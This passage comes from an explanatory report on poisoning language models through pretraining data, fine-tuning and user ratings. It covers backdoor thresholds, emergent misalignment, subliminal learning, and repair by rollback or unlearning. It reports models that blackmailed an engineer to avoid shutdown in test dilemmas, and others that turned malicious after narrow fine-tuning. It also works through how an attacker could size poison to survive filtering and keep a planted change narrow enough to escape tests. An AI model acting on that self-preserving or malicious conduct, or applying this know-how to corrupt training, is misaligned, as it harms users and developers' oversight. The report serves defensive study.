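Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment on pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Larger models got more clean text, as they would in practice, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest.

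Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt, but they did not learn to lie, leak secrets or help with crimes.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the largest model. The effect was much the same even though the share differed by a factor of about 20.

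Souly and colleagues also tried a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the formula that best fitted the success rate $S$ was

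$$S = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues found the formula through an automated search and warn that slightly different data could have produced a different one, so it summarises these runs and is not a general law.

Neither 30 nor 250 is a fixed requirement. The number also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to switch to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest value. A hundredfold increase in clean data changed the requirement far less in the Llama experiment. Further training on correct behaviour also removed most of the backdoor's effect, so a backdoor planted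 in pretraining might not survive until release.

### More complicated behaviour

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested something harder, which was teaching a small agent to carry out a hidden harmful action under a chosen condition. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

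The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the poisoning was concealed. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models almost never misbehaved without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27. Some clean data therefore helps an attacker, because it teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

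Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also planted a harmful action in agents, but during pretraining. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. After clean fine-tuning, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger, but on only 10.5% with another. When they poisoned only 0.0005%, about as much text as the 250 documents, the attack was much weaker but still worked occasionally. More complicated behaviour probably needs more poisoned text, even if the amount needed doesn't grow with the clean data.

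### An attacker who can only rate answers

The attackers in the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments wrote the training examples themselves. A chatbot user can only choose prompts and rate the answers the model writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this limited control is enough to change what a model treats as true.

It can be enough because a model's answers vary. Suppose that a model responds to some prompt with a false statement with probability $p$ and with a true one otherwise. The attacker gives the false statement a thumbs-up, which counts as a reward of 1, and the true one earns 0. Under the policy gradient method that Cursor uses, the average push towards the false statement is proportional to

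$$p(1-p).$$

If the model never makes the false statement, the attacker has nothing to reward, and if it always does, a reward can't make it more likely. When the model makes the statement with probability $p=0.001$, the push is about 0.001. At $p=0.5$ it is 0.25, about 250 times as strong. An attacker therefore benefits from prompts that sometimes get the answer he wants. Since the same weights produce the model's answers to related questions, a change rewarded in one context can carry over to another.

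Hillel and colleagues checked that models vary enough. Their prompts led GPT-5 to produce the attacker's statement 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion weights produced it 47% and 68% of the time. They then trained the open models, mainly one called Zephyr, on datasets that simulated the resulting feedback. Most of the training used KTO, a preference-tuning method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

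One experiment tested whether poisoned feedback could train Zephyr to treat an invented African animal called a "wag" as real. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. Zephyr chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question they wanted to influence. When the attacker could write the training examples directly, the figure was 97%. Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer relying on such a test would not have detected the attack.

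Tests with fake financial news gave the clearest evidence on how the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data matter. A hundred poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and even when Hillel and colleagues added 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the fake news 73% of the time. Before any poisoning, the model chose it 34% of the time, so the attack roughly doubled an existing error rate.

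A two-option question makes the attack easier because it shows the model the false claim, which the model then only has to pick. The effect mostly disappeared in answers to open questions such as "What is a wag?" Models trained on up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% of them poisoned, gave answers based on their earlier training. A preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, produced false answers 16% of the time. No run combined 5,000 poisoned examples with a much larger amount of clean data, so nobody knows whether that result depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

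The attack worked much better on code. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write both versions, so training only had to change which one it tended to write. If so, getting a model to recommend a well-known invoicing program over a rival's may be easier than teaching it about an invented animal.

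The results also depend on the training method. When Hillel and colleagues switched to direct preference optimisation, they reported effects of 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers. These effects are much smaller than their main result, though they call them comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found weak effects with this method, after poisoning 10% of the comparisons to make models express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. The poisoning succeeded 30% of the time with one model and 7% with another. The models had partly learned to rank the hostile answers higher, but often did not write such answers.

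Hillel and colleagues poisoned only small models, none of which had the private safeguards a commercial developer might use. The experiments show that ratings alone can change a model's preferences between behaviours it already has. They are much weaker evidence that ratings can plant new facts that the model will state without being asked.

### Poison at successive stages

A developer usually trains a model in several stages, often with data from different sources. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned two of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers, and in preference tuning it learned from comparisons. The attacker wanted it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, using direct preference optimisation, the results were:

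| Poison in the example answers | Poison in the comparisons | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Clean preference tuning completely suppressed the attack when only the example answers were poisoned, but a small amount of the same poison strengthened the attack on the comparisons. Checking the example answers alone could therefore have made the attack seem harmless. The percentages in the two columns are shares of different datasets. Those in the first column are shares of the 4,500 examples in which the model should refuse a request, so 0.5% is only about 22 examples.

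The combination mattered even more when Sanderson and colleagues used a reward model and reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr had. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the comparisons corrupted, but poisoning both often worked on larger models, though the 1.7-billion-weight model resisted it.

This could matter for a company that updates its model every week. A small effect left over from one update might make the next easier to poison, even if each batch of data looked harmless on its own. That is a conjecture, because Sanderson and colleagues combined different kinds of training rather than repeating one kind on successive batches of user feedback.

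### Why the count might matter more than the share

A simplified calculation helps explain these results. Suppose training processes examples in batches of 100, and each batch moves the weights by the average of its examples' pushes. Each poisoned example pushes one unit towards the attacker's goal. The clean examples concern other subjects, so on average they push neither towards nor away from that goal.

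With 100 poisoned examples and 9,900 clean ones, there are 100 batches. Each poisoned example contributes 1/100 of a unit to its batch's average, so together they move the model

$$100 \times \frac{1}{100} = 1 \text{ unit}.$$

Adding clean examples to bring the total to a million increases training from 100 steps to 10,000, but the poisoned examples still contribute one unit. The model learns other things from the extra data without unlearning what the attacker taught it.

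In practice, clean examples can also push the model towards or away from the attacker's goal. If each of the 9,900 pushes by 0.1 in a random direction, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{9900} \approx 10$ before the division by 100, compared with 100 from the poison. But if each pushes by just 0.01 away from the goal, their total is 99, which cancels nearly all of the poison's effect. Adding more of these examples would reverse the poison's effect.

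The share of poisoned examples therefore matters again when honest feedback covers the same subject as the poison. Similarly, a spammer had to outweigh the honest votes on his own mail, but not the billions of votes on everyone else's. By this reasoning, an attacker would find it easier to change a model's answers about an obscure company than about a famous one.

Hillel and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. *TraceGuard* (2026), which studied models trained on pairs of images and text, describes the same pattern, in which clean pairs spread their influence over many concepts while successful poison concentrates it on one target.

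Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which someone called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete name from a nineteenth-century book. When Michael asked about other subjects, only 8.1% of the answers sounded nineteenth-century. After they added 20,000 examples in which other people asked the same question and received current names, the figure for Michael rose to 71.9%, while other people seldom got such answers.

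In the original 600 examples, the model couldn't tell whether the old-fashioned answers went with Michael or with questions about birds. The clean examples showed that birds were not the reason, which left Michael. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple formula for the strength of the learned behaviour:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ measures how similar the two kinds are (from 0 to 1), and $a$ and $c$ are constants that describe how hard it is for training to change the model. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives a strength of 0.06. So the formula requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, which clean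 data can't replace. In a related experiment with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour only when there were at least about 500 poisoned examples.

Clean data usually had to resemble the poison to have this effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the ordinary bird questions with general instructions, the old-fashioned answers almost never appeared. They also cite an earlier study in which clean data weakened a similar attack. Clean data can weaken, strengthen or barely change an attack, depending on what it contains.

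### Where the explanation is untested

The effect of poisoned examples depends heavily on how the developer combines examples in training. If the developer averaged the million examples from the calculation into a single step, the poison would move the model by only 0.0001 units, compared with 0.01 for the dataset of 10,000, so the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, would determine the outcome. Cursor needs large batches because feedback is noisy, so its training may dilute an attacker's examples more than the experiments suggest, but nobody has published a test of this.

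When poisoned examples are extremely sparse, their effect may also wear off between training steps. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data weakened the behaviour again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, saw no such weakening in pretraining when poisoned examples made up a very small share of the data. A mathematical analysis, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), also derives different scaling rules for different conditions, which suggests that no single rule covers every case.

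An attack's success depends on how many poisoned examples reach training, which can be far fewer than the attacker submits. Suppose a company collects 10 million ratings but trains on a random 100,000. To get 250 poisoned examples into that sample, an attacker would have to submit about 25,000. If the company collected ten times as many ratings and kept the sample the same size, the attacker would need about 250,000. A large user base can therefore still protect a developer that trains on a small random sample of its feedback. A cap on ratings per user would also force the attacker to use more accounts.

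No published experiment has tested any of this on a leading commercial model with real user feedback. The most useful new experiment would keep the number of false ratings fixed, increase the number of honest ratings on the same subject, and then ask the model open questions. Hillel and colleagues' clean examples were general feedback, so they show how well an attack survives among unrelated conversations, but not how well it survives when users who know the right answer vote for it.

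## Whether a poisoned update stays narrow or spreads

A few hundred poisoned examples can change how a model handles one subject. The damage is much greater if the change spreads to other subjects. Experiments have produced both narrow changes and changes that spread.

A poisoned spam filter can only misfile mail, and in a simple filter an engineer can calculate which messages a poisoned example will affect. Suppose that training on a message with word counts $x_i$ moves each word's weight by $\eta x_i$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The score of another message, with word counts $x'_i$, then changes by

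$$\eta \sum_i x_i x'_i.$$

The sum is zero unless the two messages share a word, so an advertisement for scaffolding has no effect on a wedding invitation that uses none of the same words.

There is a similar formula for language models. If a small training step makes answer $a$ to prompt $s$ more likely, the log-probability of answer $a'$ to a different prompt $s'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s').$$

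Each gradient lists how strongly every weight affects the probability of one answer. All answers depend on the same billions of weights, so the dot product of two gradients is almost never exactly zero, and nobody can tell its size by reading the two prompts. To find out how far an update spreads, researchers generally have to train a model and test it.

### From insecure code to robbing banks

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

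In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers, which a person checking the data is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

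In these experiments the researchers wrote the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, using an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment spread in that case too, so a score alone can cause it. But the grader rewarded wrong answers throughout training, whereas dishonest users would contribute only some of the ratings.

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in particular areas, such as cybersecurity, and found that misalignment could appear in other areas. If training on user feedback has the same effect, CodeBot, the hypothetical assistant that learned to give way to security professionals, might change in ways that none of its users rewarded.

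### How reliably misalignment spreads

The size of the original effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the results, because any fine-tuning can slightly erode a model's safety training. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs.

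The misalignment also appeared late. One of the two susceptible models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, before its other answers had measurably changed. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. A developer that makes small updates might therefore avoid the problem. But small updates could add up, and nobody has tested a long series of them.

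Insecure code may be a weak cause of misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used other harmful datasets and found the effect in models with as few as 500 million weights. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found it in newer models of about 30 billion weights, including Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3.1, after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The effect is real, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that differences in answer length had distorted some results.

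Ordinary human writing can also cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the answers with the most votes or those with the fewest. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the unpopular answers caused more. Part of the damage therefore probably came from fine-tuning itself rather than from anything wrong with the answers.

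Independent researchers can't easily check whether the best current models are as susceptible. In June 2026, GPT-4.1 was still the largest leading model the public could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

### Why bad advice might spread

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the many kinds of characters in a model's pretraining text. Some of those characters give bad advice, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens what the model has learned about them. The same characters also do other harmful things, such as robbing banks, so the model's bad behavior can spread beyond the kind of advice it was fine-tuned on.

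The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar components in four open models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination.

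Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from real chatbot users and measured how much the original model's internal activity on each one differed from its activity on the harmful training data. The greater the difference, the less malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern in a model instructed to play an evil character, and they reject the idea that the training turns a model into such a character. Rewriting the training data in another format, for example by turning medical advice into computer code with the same content, reduced misalignment by about half.

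Both explanations could be partly right, since a prompt that resembles the training data might also activate the villainous component more strongly. The difference matters because if the same few components are always responsible, a developer could monitor them after every update. But Li and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and when they removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. So a monitor built for one kind of poisoned data might miss another.

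Neither account fully explains why training doesn't just produce a model that gives bad medical advice and is otherwise normal. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes making such models by adding a penalty for any change in behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training tended towards the general change, which a later version of the work, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found to be more stable and efficient than the narrow one. A developer, unlike an attacker who only supplies data, could add this penalty. It might limit the spread of poison that nobody had identified, but it would also restrict what the model could learn from honest users.

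### Preferences hidden in numbers

Emergent misalignment starts with harmful examples that a careful reader could in principle find, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, works through data that gives such a reader nothing to find. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

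Later studies disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a common type of adapter, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one. An untrained model did so in 9%.

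Feng and colleagues corrected part of this account. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each adapter and found that smaller adapters produced a stronger effect. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student trained through the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. The researchers reported results for the step size that produced the most transfer, so these figures show the effect near its strongest. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found similar transfer in models that also process images, and this transfer also increased with the amount of data from the teacher.

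Small adapters and bounded updates may be less cautious choices than they seem. Hidden preferences passed most easily through small adapters, and when Feng and colleagues penalised large changes to the weights, the preference became stronger. They suspect that such limits push training towards simple solutions, and "prefers cats" accounts for the lists of numbers more simply than thousands of separate facts about them.

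Users don't normally supply lists of numbers for training, but they do choose between answers, and those choices can carry a hidden preference too. Feng and colleagues tested a method called logit-linear selection, which picks pairs from an existing set of comparisons. Let $r^+$ be the preferred answer to prompt $p$, $r^-$ the rejected one, and $h$ an instruction such as "you love owls". Each pair gets the score

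$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p,h)}{\pi(r^- \mid p,h)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}.$$

Suppose a model normally assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one, and six times the probability when given the instruction. The pair's score, $w$, is then $\log(6/2) = \log 3$, or about 1.1. Training on the pairs with the highest scores can give a model the preference described in the instruction, even though nobody wrote any of the answers for that purpose.

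An attacker could in theory vote only on pairs with high scores, and each vote would look reasonable. But he would need the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, or a closely related open model. Cloud and colleagues thought that the teacher and student had to start from the same model, and later work has found only weak transfer between different models. The experiments also trained models only on the selected pairs, so it is unclear how much of the preference would remain if those pairs were mixed with millions of honest votes.

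The more immediate risk is for developers who use one version of a model to write training data for the next. If the old version has picked up an unwanted trait, removing every mention of it from the data may not keep it out of the new one.

### What false facts do to other answers

An attacker might also want a model to learn something false. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 500 million to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 simple facts. Some of the text was false, claiming, for instance, that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. It imitated news stories, encyclopedia articles, forum posts and other styles.

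When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answers 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they did so 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. They also gave the false answers when the questions were worded differently. In Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but they gave a different wrong answer more often than the false one from the training text.

The effects on other tasks varied. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, much further than after similar training on true statements. Most results on two tests of truthfulness and alignment barely changed, while the largest model got better at formal logic. Models trained only on false text also became easier to manipulate with malicious prompts.

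It is hard to know what this means for a commercial model. Churina and colleagues trained their models only on the 52 facts, and after long training some models repeated themselves or produced fragments when asked to explain their answers. Some of the wider damage may therefore come from repeatedly training a small model on very few statements. The changed facts are better evidence about poisoning, but they changed only when false text made up a large share of the training text on the subject.

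### Lessons that didn't spread

Developers often have the opposite problem, because good behaviour they teach in one setting fails to appear in others. Anthropic ran into this after some of its models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model did the right thing. Its rate of misbehaviour in the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3%, and to about 1% with more data. Yet the model did no better on separate audits of its behaviour.

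Another dataset, about one twenty-eighth the size, contained conversations in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave them careful advice. Training on it reduced misbehaviour in the test as much as the larger dataset had, and the model also did better on an audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

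These researchers were trying to improve a model, so their results are only indirect evidence about poisoning, but they suggest that the effects of training examples spread further when the examples include general reasons. If so, a hundred answers that recommend an invoicing program might change only how the model answers questions about invoicing, while a hundred that argue for putting sponsors ahead of users might change much more.

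Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report exceptions in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on larger models. But these methods were the best results of a long search for ones that worked, and an ordinary round of training involves no such search.

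The experiments don't establish that bad lessons spread more easily than good ones, partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. Someone looking for harm counts a bad lesson as having spread when 6% of answers turn malicious, while a developer who wants a model to behave well everywhere would say a good lesson had failed to spread if it changed only 6% of answers.

### What happens when most of the data is honest

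Most of these experiments trained on harmful data alone, but poisoned feedback would arrive mixed with honest feedback. Wang and colleagues varied the mixture in datasets of 6,000 examples. Bad health advice caused broad misalignment when it made up 25% of the examples, or 1,500. Insecure code had to make up 75%, or 4,500. Because the dataset's size was fixed, these results don't show whether the effect depends on the number of bad examples or their share. But both counts are well above the 200 poisoned examples that made a small model skip a security check.

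The villainous component was already more active at 5% poison, when the model still passed every test of its answers. Smaller amounts of poison may therefore start a change too weak to show in a model's answers.

Mixing in honest data can also hide the spread instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data could pass standard tests, yet become broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the harmful examples. The experiment with Michael's old-fashioned bird names had a similar result. A model updated on mostly honest feedback could likewise develop a fault that affects many topics but appears only in a few situations.

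The same data can also affect two models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models generalised from it differently. An attacker who tested poisoned data on an open model could therefore get a different result on the model he was targeting.

### Which kind of change an attacker would want

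Most attackers with something to gain would want a narrow change. A seller wants a model to recommend his invoicing program but otherwise work normally, so that people keep using the model. A government that wants to influence answers about a war has the same interest.

A narrow change is also much harder to find. If a fraction $f$ of prompts triggers a fault, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen test prompts reveal it is

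$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If a broad fault affects 6% of answers, a test of 100 random prompts has a 99.8% chance of revealing it. In the invoicing example, 10,000 of an assistant's 100 million users ask about invoicing programs each month. If every user asks 100 questions a month, about one question in a million concerns these programs. A test of 10,000 random prompts would have a 1% chance of including one, and a single biased recommendation might look like a reasonable opinion. To find the fault, a tester would have to think of asking about invoicing.

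Someone planting insecure code also wants a narrow change, but he has to be more careful, because training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. If he used too much, the model might start misbehaving outside of coding, for example by recommending bank robbery, and expose the attack. The experiments with mixed data suggest that he could avoid this by using less.

Pranksters and saboteurs are more likely to want a broad change, because they want people to notice it. They would need more poison, and the developer would probably discover the fault quickly, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. That update also shows that pre-release tests can miss a fault that becomes obvious to users within days.

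## Whether a poisoned update can be undone

OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o with the previous version. It could do this because users noticed the fault within days and OpenAI knew which update had caused it. If a developer discovers a fault later, it may have to retrain the model without the bad data, train the unwanted behaviour away or edit the weights directly, all of which require some knowledge of the attack.

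| Repair | What the developer must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to a saved version | When the fault began | Everything the model has learned since |
| Retrain without the bad data | Which examples were poisoned | Computing power, and the search for the poison |
| Train the behaviour away | What the fault is, and often what triggers it | Little computing power, but the fault may survive |
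| Edit the weights | What triggers the fault | Little computing power, but possible damage to other behaviour |

### Why filters are easier to repair

A word-counting filter such as SpamBayes can forget a message exactly, because its scores depend only on counts. Suppose the building firm finds the 100 advertisements that turned "scaffolding" into a spammy word. It subtracts them, leaving 5,000 spam emails, of which 2 contain the word, and the raw score falls from 0.83 back to

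$$\frac{2/5000}{2/5000+20/5000} \approx 0.09.$$

The filter is now identical to one that never saw the advertisements.

More complicated filters don't allow this subtraction, but they are easy to retrain. The payments company that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described retrains daily. Spam and fraud change quickly, which makes old examples much less useful, so an engineer who distrusts a month of data can often drop it. Recipients' complaints about spam that gets through reveal many faults, though fewer people notice when legitimate mail goes missing.

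Replacing a poisoned classifier doesn't correct the provider's other records. If forged "Not Spam" clicks have raised a spammer's reputation, it stays high until someone recalculates it without those clicks. A poisoned filter can also add wrong labels to the training data. Suppose it delivers 10,000 copies of an advertisement and 3,000 recipients report it. A system that treats unreported mail as legitimate will mislabel the other 7,000 copies. Those labels come from honest users who didn't report the advertisement, so an engineer could delete all of the attacker's clicks and still retrain on them.

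### What a rollback loses

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Suppose an attacker poisons one update and Cursor discovers the fault three weeks later. By then it could have released

$$\frac{21 \times 24}{5} \approx 101 \text{ versions}.$$

Storing them all would be easy. At 140 gigabytes each, the size of Llama 3 70B, they would take up about 14 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

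Finding the last clean version need not take long either. The developer tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeats. Seven tests are enough for 101 versions if the test is reliable and the fault never disappears once it has begun. Someone who knows that an assistant is pushing a particular invoicing program could write such a test. The test would be less useful if the poison arrived gradually, because the first version to fail might come long after the first poisoned update. In OpenAI's experiments with bad advice, Wang and colleagues saw a model's internal activity change before its answers failed any test. Restoring a version from before the last one that passed would be safer, but it would lose more of what the model had learned.

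The rollback in this example discards about 100 good updates to remove one bad one. If each good update had raised the share of edits that programmers keep by 0.02 percentage points, the rollback would lower Composer's share by 2 points. Each update also uses billions of tokens of interaction, so the discarded updates would have used hundreds of billions.

Cursor would still have those records, but it couldn't simply train on them again. The method that Jackson and colleagues describe needs feedback on the version being trained, and these records contain feedback on versions descended from the poisoned one. To recover the lost learning properly, Cursor would have to collect new feedback, perhaps for another three weeks. A company that updates its model once a month from a stored set of comparisons can recover more easily, by deleting the suspect comparisons and rerunning the training.

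An operator can't simply cancel a poisoned update and keep the hundred that followed, because those updates built on weights the poison had already changed. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a series of tasks one after another. They corrupted the images for a single task, without using any knowledge of the model or the other tasks. The model then did worse on earlier tasks and was less able to learn later ones. They propose finding the bad task by comparing how each task changes the weights. That might also help to identify when an attack on a language model occurred, though a task with corrupted images is much easier to detect than a few hundred false ratings.

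### Retraining when some of the poison is missing

A developer has to find the poisoned data before it can undo the damage. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer may have to start again from random weights. One training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Poisoned feedback is much cheaper to undo, because the developer can restart from the last clean version.

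Removing most of the poisoned data may not be enough to undo a poisoned update. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that when 1% of a classifier's training data was manipulated, retraining failed to remove the harm even after 80% of the manipulated examples were identified and deleted. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the new model learns the same trigger from the poisoned examples that remain.

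This follows from the evidence that the poison count matters more than the share. If $k$ poisoned examples are enough for an attack and the developer finds a fraction $d$ of them, the attack survives retraining when the attacker has supplied at least

$$\frac{k}{1-d}$$

examples. With $k=250$, he needs 1,250 to survive a search that finds 80% of them, and 25,000 to survive one that finds 99%. A good search therefore makes the attack much more expensive, but a patient attacker can allow for it in advance.

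Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples, using far less computing power than retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real developer would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. None matched full retraining across the different attacks. The models were small by current standards (an image classifier and GPT-2 with 355 million weights), so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

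One crude attack had cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. The simplest method, further training on clean data, raised it to 86.7%, not far below the 89.2% that retraining achieved, while three of the other methods left the classifier no more accurate than chance. But further training usually failed when the poison affected only chosen inputs. Most of the methods also passed a common test of unlearning, which checks whether a model still shows signs of having trained on particular examples, even though they hadn't worked.

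Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poison may move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more training. It may also move them in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. If $v$ is the change in weights that would remove the poison and $g$ is the step that clean training takes, the step makes progress only to the extent that

$$g \cdot v > 0.$$

In a simple regression model, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the product was close to zero and clean training removed little of the poison. The same geometry fits what happens when developers try to remove a fault from a language model through training, but nobody has shown that it explains those failures.

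### Faults that further training removes, and faults that survive it

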